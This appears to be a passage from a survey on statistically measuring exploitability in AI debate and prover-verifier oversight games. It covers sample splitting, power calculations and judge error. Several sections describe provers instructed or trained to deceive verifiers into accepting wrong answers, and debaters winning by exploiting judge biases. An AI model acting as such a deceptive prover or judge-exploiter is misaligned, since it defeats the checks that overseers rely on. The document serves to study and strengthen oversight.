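No opponent can truly win more often than the best possible one, so any opponent's true win rate gives a lower bound on the gap. How close that bound is to the real figure depends on the search. Timbers and colleagues trained opponents that recovered 93% of one agent's exploitability in Leduc poker, which is small enough for an exact calculation. In a larger poker game, their trained opponents recovered 99% of the exploitability of a player that moved at random, but only 69% for a player that always called. An older method that relies on poker rules of thumb recovered 65% for the random player and 99% for the one that always called, because its rules assume an opponent who always calls.

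A search for exploits can also find nothing. In chess, Timbers and colleagues found an exploit against a program trained for 50,000 batches, but not against programs trained for 100,000 or more. They suspect that the opponent they trained to find exploits never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. Bob would have the same problem if he never won a verdict. Rewarding him for the share of several votes he wins helps, because he then gets some reward for a critique that sways one vote in eight.

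They also suggest recording how much training it took to find an exploit. A strong chess player with one obscure losing line and a player that always resigns have the same exploitability, but an opponent needs far more training to learn to beat the strong player.

### A lucky choice overstates it

The opposite error occurs when the experimenter tries several opponents and reports the best. Suppose ten versions of Bob are all as good as the current one, and each would win half its contests against a frozen Alice. The experimenter runs 300 contests for each. The standard error of each win rate, its typical distance from the truth, is √(0.25/300), or 2.9 points. The highest of ten independent results is on average 1.54 standard errors above the truth, so the best Bob will appear to win 54.4%, a gap of 4.4 points due entirely to chance.

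The table gives the average size of this error for other designs.

| Equally good opponents | 100 contests each | 300 contests each | 1,000 contests each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 1.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 11.2 | 6.5 | 3.6 |

If all the opponents face the same solutions by Alice, they share some of their luck and the error is smaller.

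The overestimate can be much larger when Bob chooses among critiques of a single solution. In an extreme case, the judge's vote on every critique Bob can write is a coin flip. If he samples ten critiques, collects one vote on each and submits one that won, counting those same votes as the result gives him a win rate of 99.9%, because at least one of the ten almost always wins. A fresh vote on the chosen critique would favour him only half the time. With eight votes per critique, the best of the ten still gets 76% of its votes on average.

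The errors from a weak search and a lucky choice can also offset each other. If Alice's true gap is 5 points but each of the ten Bobs really gains only 1, the highest measured gain among them will average 5.4 points. This is close to the true gap even though the search found only a fifth of it.

### Choosing on one half, scoring on the other

Experimenters can correct for the lucky choice by using separate data to choose the opponent and to score it. They can divide each Bob's 300 contests in two, pick the winner on the first 150 and report only its result on the other 150, since luck in the first half doesn't carry over to the second. The score is then less precise, with a standard error of 4.1 points instead of 2.9. It is often more efficient to use all 300 contests for choosing and then run 300 new ones for the winner alone, which adds only a tenth to the total number of contests when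 there are ten candidates.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) applied this method to a game with no judge, which makes it a clean example. In matching pennies, one player wins more when the two choices match, and the other wins more when they differ. Predictable players lose, so both need to randomise. Foster raised one of the first player's prizes to as much as eight times the base amount. In equilibrium that player should still choose each action half the time, but when the prize was largest, all six models picked the action offering it in at least 95% of replies. Some runs also gave the models a tool that returned a random number.

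Foster measured exploitability by randomly splitting the replies to each prompt in half, using one half to choose the opponent's action and the other to measure what that action earned. The opponent has only two actions, so the search covers both. The table shows the opponent's gain as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Without the random-number tool | With the tool |
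|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% (20.1 to 31.4) | −1.5% (−7.3 to 4.3) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% (17.9 to 29.3) | 3.7% (−1.9 to 9.3) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% (20.2 to 22.8) | 3.9% (2.1 to 5.8) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% (13.3 to 18.5) | 6.6% (4.0 to 9.2) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% (21.3 to 26.9) | 11.1% (8.9 to 13.3) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% (53.4 to 59.0) | 13.7% (10.1 to 17.3) |

Splitting matters a lot here because Claude Haiku 5.5 gave only ten replies to each prompt. A perfect randomiser that replies ten times chooses its more common action 6.2 times on average. In the version of the game where every prize is either the base amount or double, an opponent chosen and scored on the same ten replies would seem to gain 8.2%. That is more than the measured gains against four of the six models with the tool.

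The estimated gain against Claude Haiku 5.5 is −1.5%, even though a true best reply can never earn less than the equilibrium payoff. The estimate can be negative because an opponent that sees only five replies sometimes picks the wrong action, and the five replies used to score its choice are noisy too. Rounding negative gains up to zero would bring back the upward error, so Foster keeps them.

The result also doesn't prove that Claude Haiku 5.5 can't be exploited. The interval reaches 4.3%, and an opponent that knew the model's exact probabilities could do better than one that inferred them from five replies. Foster's bounds for such an opponent run from 0 to 14.3%. Sample splitting corrects for luck in choosing the opponent but not for a weak search, so the estimate is still a lower bound. Foster also designed the analysis after reading the replies, which leaves some room for choices that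 suited the data.

Averaging over prompts can completely hide a gap. When the two actions had equal prizes, Gemma 4 without the tool chose whichever action came first in the prompt, in all 1,440 replies as the first player. Foster listed each action first half the time, so the overall split was an ideal 50–50, but an opponent who knew the order could have won every round. A debater such as Alice would have the same weakness if she used two styles of argument equally often across a set of questions but always used the same one on any given question.

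In debate, the experimenter also has to decide what to split. New votes on the same transcript remove only the effect of luck in the judge's votes. New solutions by Alice to the same questions test whether Bob's attack depended on her exact wording. New questions test whether he has found a general weakness. This matters most for training, because a trick that works everywhere earns the most reward.

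### What the checkpoint grid can rule out

Kenton and colleagues ran their cross-play between neighbouring checkpoints spaced 5% of training apart, with Bob limited to 100 words. Against a fixed Bob, later Alices won more often until about 40% of the way through training. Against a fixed Alice, later Bobs did better until about 25%. After those points, neither player improved consistently, and the grid showed no clear cycling. Alice's accuracy on new problems also levelled off about 40% of the way through training. Kenton and colleagues cautiously conclude that both players may have stopped improving.

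Kenton and colleagues look for trends along the grid's rows and columns, which is safer than looking for its largest entry. Twenty checkpoints have 38 pairings with a neighbour. If all the players were equal and each pairing had 300 contests, the most favourable of those 38 entries would be about 6 points too high by chance. They report no intervals for the grid, so readers can't tell how small an improvement it could have revealed.

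The grid is a narrow search for a best reply because it compares each Alice with only three Bobs, all from the same run and close to her in training. Alice might have forgotten how to answer an attack that Bob used much earlier, and the grid would not show it. A slow cycle would also be hard to see, because the change over 5% of training could be smaller than the noise. The flat region is good evidence that the run had stopped producing improvements, but weak evidence that none existed. Training a new Bob at length against a frozen late Alice would be a harder test.

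Another experiment by the same team suggests that Bob had unused ability. When they froze Alice's solutions and trained Bob with the answer key, he learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones accurately. But when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict, he improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its feedback too noisy. Bob's win rate can therefore level off because of the judge, even when he can tell which solutions are correct.

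### Best-of-N debate

Sampling is a cheaper way to search than training. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research organisation that studies scalable oversight, used sampling to test whether a stronger critic makes the solver more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. For each pair of solution and critique, the judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the solution was correct. Some versions added 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took 52,500 calls to the debater per question and cost about $500.

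With all the scores in hand, the researchers could vary the strength of each player without generating anything new. A critic that picks the best of m random draws from the pool of 50 will choose the critique ranked r from the bottom with probability

(r/50)^m − ((r − 1)/50)^m.

Each critique has a 2% chance of being selected when m = 1, but when m = 10 the best critique has an 18% chance and the top five together have a 65% chance. Results for a stronger critic therefore depend on fewer critiques, so the estimate becomes noisier as the effect is expected to grow.

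The study covered 28 questions from three sources: competitive programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs. The outcome was the selected solution's accuracy, measured by an answer key or an automatic check, so a lucky judge score couldn't raise it directly. When the solver selected its programs using the judge alone, its win rate rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic removed this effect. But replacing a randomly chosen critique with the best of ten barely changed accuracy on any of the three sources.

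The most promising case was programming with rebuttals, where a stronger critic seemed to help slightly. The researchers repeatedly redrew the questions, solutions and critiques at random and recalculated the effect, but the resulting intervals were too wide to tell whether it was real. The effect also varied between questions. On five of the ten programming questions, stronger critics raised accuracy because they were more likely to find a counterexample. On at least one, where no critic could find a counterexample, choosing the most persuasive critique lowered accuracy.

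The null result concerns accuracy, which can stay the same while the win rate changes a lot. The procedure picks the critiques that most reduce the judge's score, so the stronger critic wins more often by construction. The solver could therefore still have had a large exploitability gap.

This finding also seems to conflict with the training experiment. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, and they concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. Both findings could hold, because the solver has little chance to adapt to a fixed critic when the best of 20 solutions is chosen, but plenty over thousands of training steps. Arcadia Alignment likewise suspects that a stronger critic may help only once the solver has learned to get past the ordinary one.

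### False acceptance and false rejection

In a prover-verifier game, the experimenter usually has an answer key and can separate false acceptance of wrong solutions (rate 1 − q0) from false rejection of correct ones (rate 1 − q1). Making a verifier stricter usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, since each added check can catch a wrong solution or reject a correct one.

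Exploitability here is the highest false acceptance rate that any prover can cause. The false acceptance rate on ordinary mistakes doesn't measure exploitability, because those mistakes weren't written to deceive the verifier. Each test below freezes the verifier and then attacks it.

Anil and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests in 2021, on toy problems such as finding the plus sign in an image. A verifier can do well in training by detecting a quirk in the prover's messages that reveals false claims, instead of checking the claims themselves. They therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways, by training the prover further, which gave it time to lose the quirk, and by adjusting its messages directly to raise the verifier's score. Verifiers from the prover-verifier game still rejected between 99% and 100% of false claims, while verifiers trained with a prover that always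 cooperated rejected none. (The published tables label this measure precision, but their captions call it specificity, which must be correct because precision cannot be zero for a verifier that accepts every true claim.) Anil and colleagues note that false proofs that would fool the verifier may still exist but be hard to find.

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues repeated the idea with language models from the GPT-4 family. They trained new sneaky provers against frozen verifiers from five rounds of the game, using three rewards, and counted the steps until each attack succeeded. Two of the attacks counted as successful when 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and the verifier scored them as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third attack rewarded only the verifier's score, and it counted as successful when fewer than 20% of the solutions were correct.

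The attacks generally took longer against verifiers from later rounds. Verifiers trained with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fourth round. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers trained with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Timbers and colleagues proposed measuring exploitability this way, by the effort an exploit takes. As with their chess result, a longer or cleverer attack might have worked. Kirchner and colleagues describe their attacks as "far from complete".

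A much lighter attack needs no training. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) gave the prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correct answers to 198 difficult science questions and told it to defend a wrong answer to each. The verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, could challenge the argument for up to 12 rounds and was not told about the deception. It accepted the wrong answer in 12 runs (6.1%). When they also told the prover that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, the verifier accepted the wrong answer in 18 runs (9.1%), though the difference may be chance.

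These rates are lower than the verifier's acceptance rate for honest mistakes. When the same prover tried to answer the same 198 questions correctly, its first answer was wrong 47 times, and the verifier accepted seven of those answers unchanged, or 14.9%. This may be partly because questions hard enough to mislead the prover also mislead the verifier. But a prompt to deceive that succeeds less often than honest error is clearly far from a best reply. The 6.1% and 9.1% are therefore lower bounds on the verifier's exploitability, and probably well below the true value.

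The choice of questions matters as much as the attack. On the science questions, the verifier accepted 101 of 151 correct first answers, and its discrimination, J, was 0.52. With the same pair of models on 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the verifier accepted 134 of 417 wrong answers and 24 of 96 correct ones. Its J was −0.07, so its acceptance carried no useful information.

For some tasks, mathematics can give an upper bound on exploitability as well as a lower bound. If the verifier checks a randomly chosen part of a claim, the prover can't know in advance where to hide an error. Zhang and colleagues work out the case of a person checking a matrix product with five random tests. Under their assumptions about the person's reliability, a false product passes at most 3.3% of the time whatever the prover does, and a true one passes at least 91% of the time. The method needs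 many checks when each one covers little of the claim. For example, a conference timetable with 100 requirements might need more than 300 random checks. There is usually no such bound for free-form arguments, because nobody can say how likely a given challenge is to expose a flaw.

### When the opponent wins through the judge's bias

A successful search may find a weakness in the judge instead of the player. Timbers and colleagues saw something similar in Go. Their trained opponent beat a strong program almost every time by steering games towards positions that the program misjudged. The computer's scoring rule left the opponent's dead stones on the board, whereas human players would have removed them and awarded the program the win. The measured exploitability therefore depended on the scoring rule, and would have disappeared under the human convention.

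The same two answers apply to debate. If the question is whether training has converged, a Bob who wins by exploiting the judge's bias has shown a real gap, because training would reward that win. The gap also depends on how votes are converted into reward. Kenton and colleagues found that Bob sometimes quibbled over the wording of a problem, which won him a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. This tactic raises his reward if the reward is his share of the votes, but would gain him almost nothing if the majority decided.

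The gap must be interpreted differently if the question is who should have won. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the answer key sets the reference verdict from Alice's final answer alone, so a frozen Alice has the same true win rate whichever Bob she meets. Changing Bob changes only how often the judge errs and in which direction. Suppose Alice is right on 70 of 100 problems, and the experimenter finds two new Bobs.

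| | Current Bob | Bob who exposes errors | Bob who misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted, out of 70 | 63 | 63 | 57 |
| Wrong solutions accepted, out of 30 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Alice's measured win rate | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Judge's discrimination, J | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

Both new Bobs reveal an exploitability gap of 6 points, so we can't distinguish them by win rate alone. Training against the first would push Alice to fix her mistakes, while training against the second would push her to defend herself against false accusations.

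A debater arguing for the correct answer may still win with a bad argument. One incorrect program in the study by Arcadia Alignment was meant to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a branching network. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct after a weak critique and 0% after a strong one. The strong critique used the example of a network with a centre and two end points, for which the program's formula gives 6 steps, and gave the true answer as 4. The true answer is 5, because a walk from the centre takes one step to reach the first end point, then an average of two round trips of two steps each to reach the other. The judge reached the right verdict but accepted a false calculation, and it might accept another one used against a correct program.

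Without an answer key, the experimenter can apply sample splitting to the judge by choosing the best Bob with one judge and scoring him with another. If his advantage disappears, he was probably exploiting biases specific to the first judge. If it survives, he may have found a weakness in Alice, or a bias that both judges share. Human judges can share such a bias too. Kirchner and colleagues found that as their sneaky prover learned to fool small verifiers, people working under a time limit also became worse at spotting its errors, although the researchers warn that this pilot study had design flaws.

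## How many contests a small gap requires

In the example of the two new Bobs, Alice's measured win rate fell from 72% to 66% on 100 problems. An experimenter who saw this drop couldn't be sure that the new Bob was any better. If two equally strong Bobs each faced Alice on a separate set of 100 problems, chance would produce a gap of at least 6 points in either direction about 36% of the time. Detecting a 6-point gap reliably takes about 930 contests with each Bob.

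### Significance, power and the smallest detectable gap

A significance test starts by assuming that two players are equally good. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would then produce a gap at least as large as the measured one. By convention, a gap is significant if its p-value is below 5%. The usual test is two-sided, so gaps in either direction count.

The 5% threshold limits false alarms, but a small study can miss a true gap. Power is the probability that a study will produce a significant result when there is a true gap of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gap for which a study has a stated power, usually 80%.

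Near 50%, a win rate measured over n contests has a variance of about 0.25/n. The difference between two independent win rates therefore has a variance of 0.5/n and a standard error of √(0.5/n). A measured gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured one would fall short half the time. To reach 80% power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting the gap d equal to 2.80 × √(0.5/n) and solving for n gives

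n = 2.80² × 0.5/d² = 3.92/d² contests per player.

Comparing one win rate with a fixed 50% takes half as many contests, because only one of the two numbers is uncertain.

| True gap | Two players' win rates: contests per player | One win rate against 50%: contests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 392 | 196 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 785 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 4,900 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 19,600 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of contests required. Showing that the debater with the correct answer wins 52% of the time rather than 50% takes about 4,900 contests. With 291, the number of questions in Khan and colleagues' tournament, the chance of a significant result is only about one in ten. The measured win rate would have to reach about 56% to be significant, so a significant result would greatly overstate the 2-point gap.

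The same arithmetic applies to human judges. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates that distinguishing a win rate from 50% with 90% power takes about 2.63/d² votes, where d is the win rate's distance from 50%. Among Chatbot Arena model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, 17.6% were within 10 points of an even split, a gap that takes at least 263 votes to detect at that power. Lee concludes that inconclusive human evaluations often result from too few votes rather than from equally good models.

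A result that only just reaches significance is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes a 0.46-point gap between Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B on 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049. An exact version of the same test gives 0.054. If 0.46 points were the true gap, detecting it with 80% power would take about twice as many questions.

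### Giving both players the same questions

Two players who face different questions may score differently only because one got an easier set. Giving both players the same questions removes this source of chance. Only the questions that one player wins and the other loses, called discordant pairs, then provide evidence about which player is better. McNemar's test checks whether these wins split evenly between the players.

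Score each question +1 if only the first player wins, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gap d. Its variance per question is almost exactly s, the share of discordant pairs, so

n = 7.85 × s/d² questions.

If the two players' verdicts were unrelated and each player won about half the time, half the pairs would be discordant and the formula would again give 3.92/d². If only 20% are discordant, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 3,900 questions instead of 9,800. In Kotawala's reanalysis of 40 comparisons between language models, pairing typically cut the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15.

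Kotawala also describes an easy mistake in this calculation. Several common calculators, including G*Power, return a sample size for two independent groups. Multiplying that figure by one minus the correlation between the players to adjust for pairing gives about half the correct number. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 questions instead of 1,028.

The formula is also too optimistic when discordant pairs are few. According to *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for fairness, an exact test needs about 30 discordant pairs to detect a three-to-one split with 80% power. With nine discordant pairs, the test reaches that power only if the underlying split is at least 91 to 9.

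Zhang and colleagues had too few to compare their two deceptive provers, which fooled the verifier on 12 and 18 of 198 science questions. Win rates this far from 50% vary less, so the calculation for independent groups uses the actual rates:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/d².

Detecting a true gap of 3 points therefore takes about 1,200 runs per prover. Both provers faced the same questions, and the paired p-value of 0.307 implies that 15 questions fooled the verifier only with the second prover and nine only with the first. If the provers' results differ on 12% of questions, a paired study would need about 1,040 questions. Pairing reduces the sample size only slightly because the two provers mostly fooled the verifier on different questions, with only three in common.

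With 198 questions, the minimum detectable effect was about 7 points, so the extra instructions would have had to more than double the prover's success rate for their effect to be detectable. The measured 3-point difference may be due to chance, so a larger study that met the 1,200 figure might still find no difference.

### The cost of judge error

The numbers so far are for gaps in the judge's own verdicts. The judge's errors shrink a gap of d in the reference verdicts to J × d, so detecting it takes about 1/J² times as many contests. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) uses a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, which gives a J of 0.85 and raises the number of contests by a factor of 1.4. With J = 0.6 the factor is 2.8, so a 5-point gap takes about 4,360 contests per player and a 2-point gap about 27,200.

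The factor is larger when players win most of their contests. For independent groups, it is exactly one over the square of the Matthews correlation coefficient. For the judge with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7 and solvers that are right about 90% of the time, the coefficient is 0.49, so the factor is about 4.

Judge error harms a paired comparison even more, because it creates discordant pairs. Suppose both players would get the same reference verdict on 90% of questions, and the judge reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, which gives a J of 0.6. The share of discordant pairs rises from 10% to about 36%, while the measured gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.2.

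| Detecting a true gap of 2 points | With reference verdicts | With a judge that is wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, contests per player | 9,800 | 27,200 |
| Same questions, 10% truly discordant | 1,960 | 19,400 |

Pairing cuts the number of contests by 80% with reference verdicts, but by less than a third with the judge in the table. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), on judging successive versions of AI agents, explains that pairing loses less of its benefit when the judge tends to make the same error on both versions' work, perhaps because some tasks are hard to judge whichever version did them. If this judge were always wrong about both players or neither, the paired study would need about 5,450 questions.

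All these figures assume that the judge errs equally often in favour of each player, since more contests can't remove a bias towards one of them.

### Contests that share a question

The formulas assume that each contest, or each pair of contests, is independent of the others. Experimenters often run several contests on each question because good questions are scarce, and those contests tend to have similar results. With m contests per question and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the win rate grows by a factor known as the design effect:

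design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose an experimenter runs four contests on each of 1,000 questions, and outcomes on the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 2.5, so the 4,000 contests give only as much precision as 1,600 independent ones.

Correlation between repetitions of the same task can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of language models editing code, repeated each of 36 tasks 13 times. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. At the high end, the 468 repetitions provide about as much information as 38 independent ones, barely more than the 36 tasks. For one model, the study had 80% power only if the true effect was at least 34.9 points, so it could neither establish nor rule out the 27.6-point effect it measured.

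Questions can also cluster by subject. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, into its 14 subjects and compared models with adjacent ranks. The typical design effect was below 2. But the fourth- and fifth-ranked models differed mainly in a few subjects, which gave a design effect of 31.5 and raised the number of questions needed to separate them from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contains. In debate, a large design effect could arise if a new checkpoint learned one trick that worked only on geometry problems.

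Repeating a question can also make an estimate more precise. Khan and colleagues had two debaters argue the same question twice, swapping answers, so the debater with the easier answer in the first debate had the harder one in the second. A debater who wins the first debate is therefore more likely to lose the second. This negative correlation puts the design effect below 1, so the two debates can give a more precise estimate than two debates on separate questions.

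### Seven training runs

The evidence for a claim about a training method also depends on the number of training runs. Kenton and colleagues report peak accuracies of 74.7% for debate and 72.6% for the baseline. These are scored against an answer key, so judge error doesn't affect the comparison directly. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the unit of analysis is an answer, a problem or a run.

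Treating every answer as an independent observation gives the most confident result. The published confidence bounds imply about 6,600 answers for debate and 9,600 for the baseline. If those answers were all independent, the 2.1-point gap would be 3.0 standard errors, which corresponds to the published probability of 0.9987 that debate has the higher peak.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that clustering by problem makes this probability too high, and they suggest averaging the attempts at each problem first, but they don't give the number of attempts. With four attempts per problem and a correlation of 0.5 among them, the gap would be 1.9 standard errors, the probability would fall to 0.97, and the result would no longer be significant in a two-sided test. If both methods were tested on the same problems, comparing them problem by problem could recover some of the lost precision.

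Counting runs is the right choice for a claim about what would happen if someone repeated debate training. Even if every run of a method reached the same true peak, the limited number of answers per run would make the measured peaks vary with a standard deviation of about 1 point. With that much variation, four debate runs and three baseline runs have 80% power only for a gap of about 2.7 points or more. Five runs of each method would lower that threshold to about 2 points, and detecting a 1-point gap would take about 17 of each.

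The four debate runs also differ in word limit or prompt, so they are not exact repetitions. Kenton and colleagues report that these runs varied about as much as the baseline runs, which gives some support for pooling them. But they chose each run's best stretch of training using the same answers they scored it on, so the peaks include some selection error. This may favour debate, because its long plateau gives more chances for a stretch to score well by luck.

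The claim that debate closed 45% of the gap to the answer checker is even less precise. If all the answers are independent, the 95% interval runs from roughly 17% to 74%. This interval doesn't account for variation between training runs, and there was only one run with the answer checker.

The evidence still favours a gain from debate, but a 2-point difference between seven runs could plausibly disappear if the runs were repeated.

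### Testing many gaps at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one of every 20 comparisons between equal players. The grid of 20 checkpoints has 38 comparisons between neighbouring Alices who face the same Bob. If Alice had stopped improving, about two of the 38 would still be significant by chance.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Kotawala calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons multiplies the required sample by 2.11. Detecting a 5-point change between any two neighbouring Alices would then require about 3,300 contests in each entry of the grid, or about 190,000 in total.

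A single test of the overall trend needs far fewer contests. For each fixed Bob, the experimenter can compare the Alice saved 5% of training earlier with the one saved 5% later, then average the differences across Bobs. Twenty evenly spaced checkpoints include ten Bobs whose two Alices both come from after the 40% mark of training. With 300 contests per entry, one comparison can reliably detect only an 11-point improvement, but the average of ten can detect a 3.6-point improvement if the contests use different questions. The average would miss a cycle in which Alice improves and then gets worse, so the experimenter still needs to look at the individual rows.

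The same problem arises when an experimenter checks the results after every batch of contests and stops at the first significant gap, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. Kotawala describes a stricter threshold that remains valid however often the experimenter checks. On MMLU-Pro, it roughly doubles the number of questions required.

### Two null results

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one's work. In their version of the solver-critic format, the solver also argues for its solution, and the critic may agree. They compared this with consultancy, in which the solver argues alone. They used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, because accuracy would reward a judge that always gave the more common verdict. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 grid puzzles.

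| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change with a critic | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 10.5 to 17.8 | below 0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 | below 0.001 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 | 0.003 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 | 0.23 |
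| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 | 0.93 |

The intervals are wide because there are so few puzzles. There were enough to detect a 14-point gain, but probably not a 5-point one.

Elasky and colleagues made about 30 comparisons. For the five in the table, they mention Holm's method, a less conservative version of the Bonferroni correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The three large gains pass, since the third has a p-value of 0.003, below its threshold of 0.017. A Bonferroni correction for all 30 comparisons would set the threshold at 0.0017, and the Claude result would not meet it.

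They estimated the uncertainty for the last two rows by redrawing the problems at random 10,000 times. The standard errors were about 1.2 and 1.7 points, so the minimum detectable effects were about 3.3 and 4.6 points. They therefore interpret the results as ruling out gains larger than about 3 to 5 points, but say the effects are "not formally equivalent to zero".

The intervals are a better guide than the minimum detectable effect to which gains the results rule out. A minimum detectable effect describes what a study could be expected to find before anyone sees the data, while the interval depends on the result. For the gpt-oss models, the interval still allows a gain of 3.7 points, which is more than the minimum detectable effect. For the smaller Qwen models, it excludes gains above 3.1 points, although the minimum detectable effect is 4.6.

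The intervals also don't include uncertainty from the choice of judge and prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the largest Qwen model fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, and the gpt-oss result changed from +1.4 to −1.6. With the original prompt but a stronger judge, the 14-point gain fell to 3.3. Running more problems with the original judge and prompt would have narrowed the intervals without showing these differences.

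*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that disagreement between judges adds variance that more questions can't reduce. Adding judges does reduce it, but related judges tend to share their errors. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how often 25 judges from only six providers changed their verdicts when the instructions were reworded. When the researchers grouped the judges by the company that trained them, two of their four claims no longer held.

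### Showing that a gap is small

To show that a gap is small, the experimenter has to choose a margin in advance and test whether the data rule out larger gaps. In the usual equivalence test, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between minus the margin and plus the margin. A p-value of 0.93 doesn't show that a critic made no difference, because a study with ten problems could easily give the same p-value even if the critic helped a great deal.

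Based on the published standard errors, the 90% intervals for Elasky and colleagues' two null results run from about −0.6 to 3.4 points and from about −3.0 to 2.6 points. Both results would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, but the first would fail with a margin of 3.

In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, Lin (2026) works through such a test for a model that answers questions about long videos. On 900 questions, a method for choosing which frames the model sees scored 1.2 points higher than evenly spaced frames. The 90% interval ran from −1.2 to 3.7, within a margin of 5 points but not 3. On the first 200 questions alone, 37 pairs were discordant and the minimum detectable effect was 8.5 points. When Lin drew random sets of 200 questions from the full 900, 35.8% reversed the direction of the result.

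Only an upper bound matters for an exploitability gap, since a best reply can't do worse than the current opponent. Suppose an experimenter wants to show that a new Bob gains less than 2 points. A one-sided 95% bound uses 1.645 standard errors in place of 1.96. If the true gain is zero, the number of contests that gives an 80% chance of success is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.5/0.02² ≈ 7,700 for each Bob.

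If two players are equally good, showing that they are within 2 points of each other in both directions takes about 10,700 contests per player. The number rises quickly if there is a true gap. If the new Bob's true gain is 1 point, showing that he gains less than 2 takes about 31,000 contests with each Bob, because the test then has to distinguish 1 point from 2.

These figures are for gains measured by the judge's verdicts. A 2-point bound on the gain under the reference verdict would take about 21,500 contests with each Bob if J were 0.6 and the judge's error rates were the same for both Bobs. Either bound covers only the Bob that the experimenter tested.

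## Repeated votes and panels of judges

Small gaps in win rate can take thousands of contests to detect, and every contest needs a new transcript. Having the judge read each transcript several times, or showing it to several judges, usually takes less work than running more contests. The extra votes make a win rate more precise, but often by much less than the same number of independent votes would.

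### What another vote adds

Suppose a judge could read one transcript endlessly. The share of votes it gave Alice would settle at some value, the transcript's underlying score. A measured win rate is uncertain because these scores differ between contests and because a single vote is a noisy reading of the score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) splits the variance of a model's average score into these two parts. With k votes on each of n contests,

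variance of the win rate = (between + within/k)/n.

"Between" is the variance of the underlying scores across contests, and "within" is the average variance of a single vote on one transcript. More contests shrink both parts, but more votes per transcript shrink only the "within" part.

The vote correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between contests. It is 1 if the judge always repeats its first vote, and 0 if every transcript has the same underlying score. At a 50% win rate, the total variance of a single vote is 0.25. If ρ is 0.8, 0.20 of this lies between contests and 0.05 within them, and averaging eight votes per contest reduces the total to 0.206. This lowers the standard error by about 9%, the same reduction as judging 21% more contests once each. If ρ is 0.2, eight votes lower the standard error by about 45%, and matching that with single votes would take more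 than three times as many contests.

| Vote correlation | How often two votes disagree | Cut in standard error, 2 votes | 8 votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 5% | 9% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13% | 25% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 23% | 45% | 55% |

Two votes per transcript are enough to estimate the correlation between repeated votes, because the within-transcript variance is half the rate at which the two votes differ. If a judge's two votes differ on 10% of transcripts, the within-transcript variance is 0.05.

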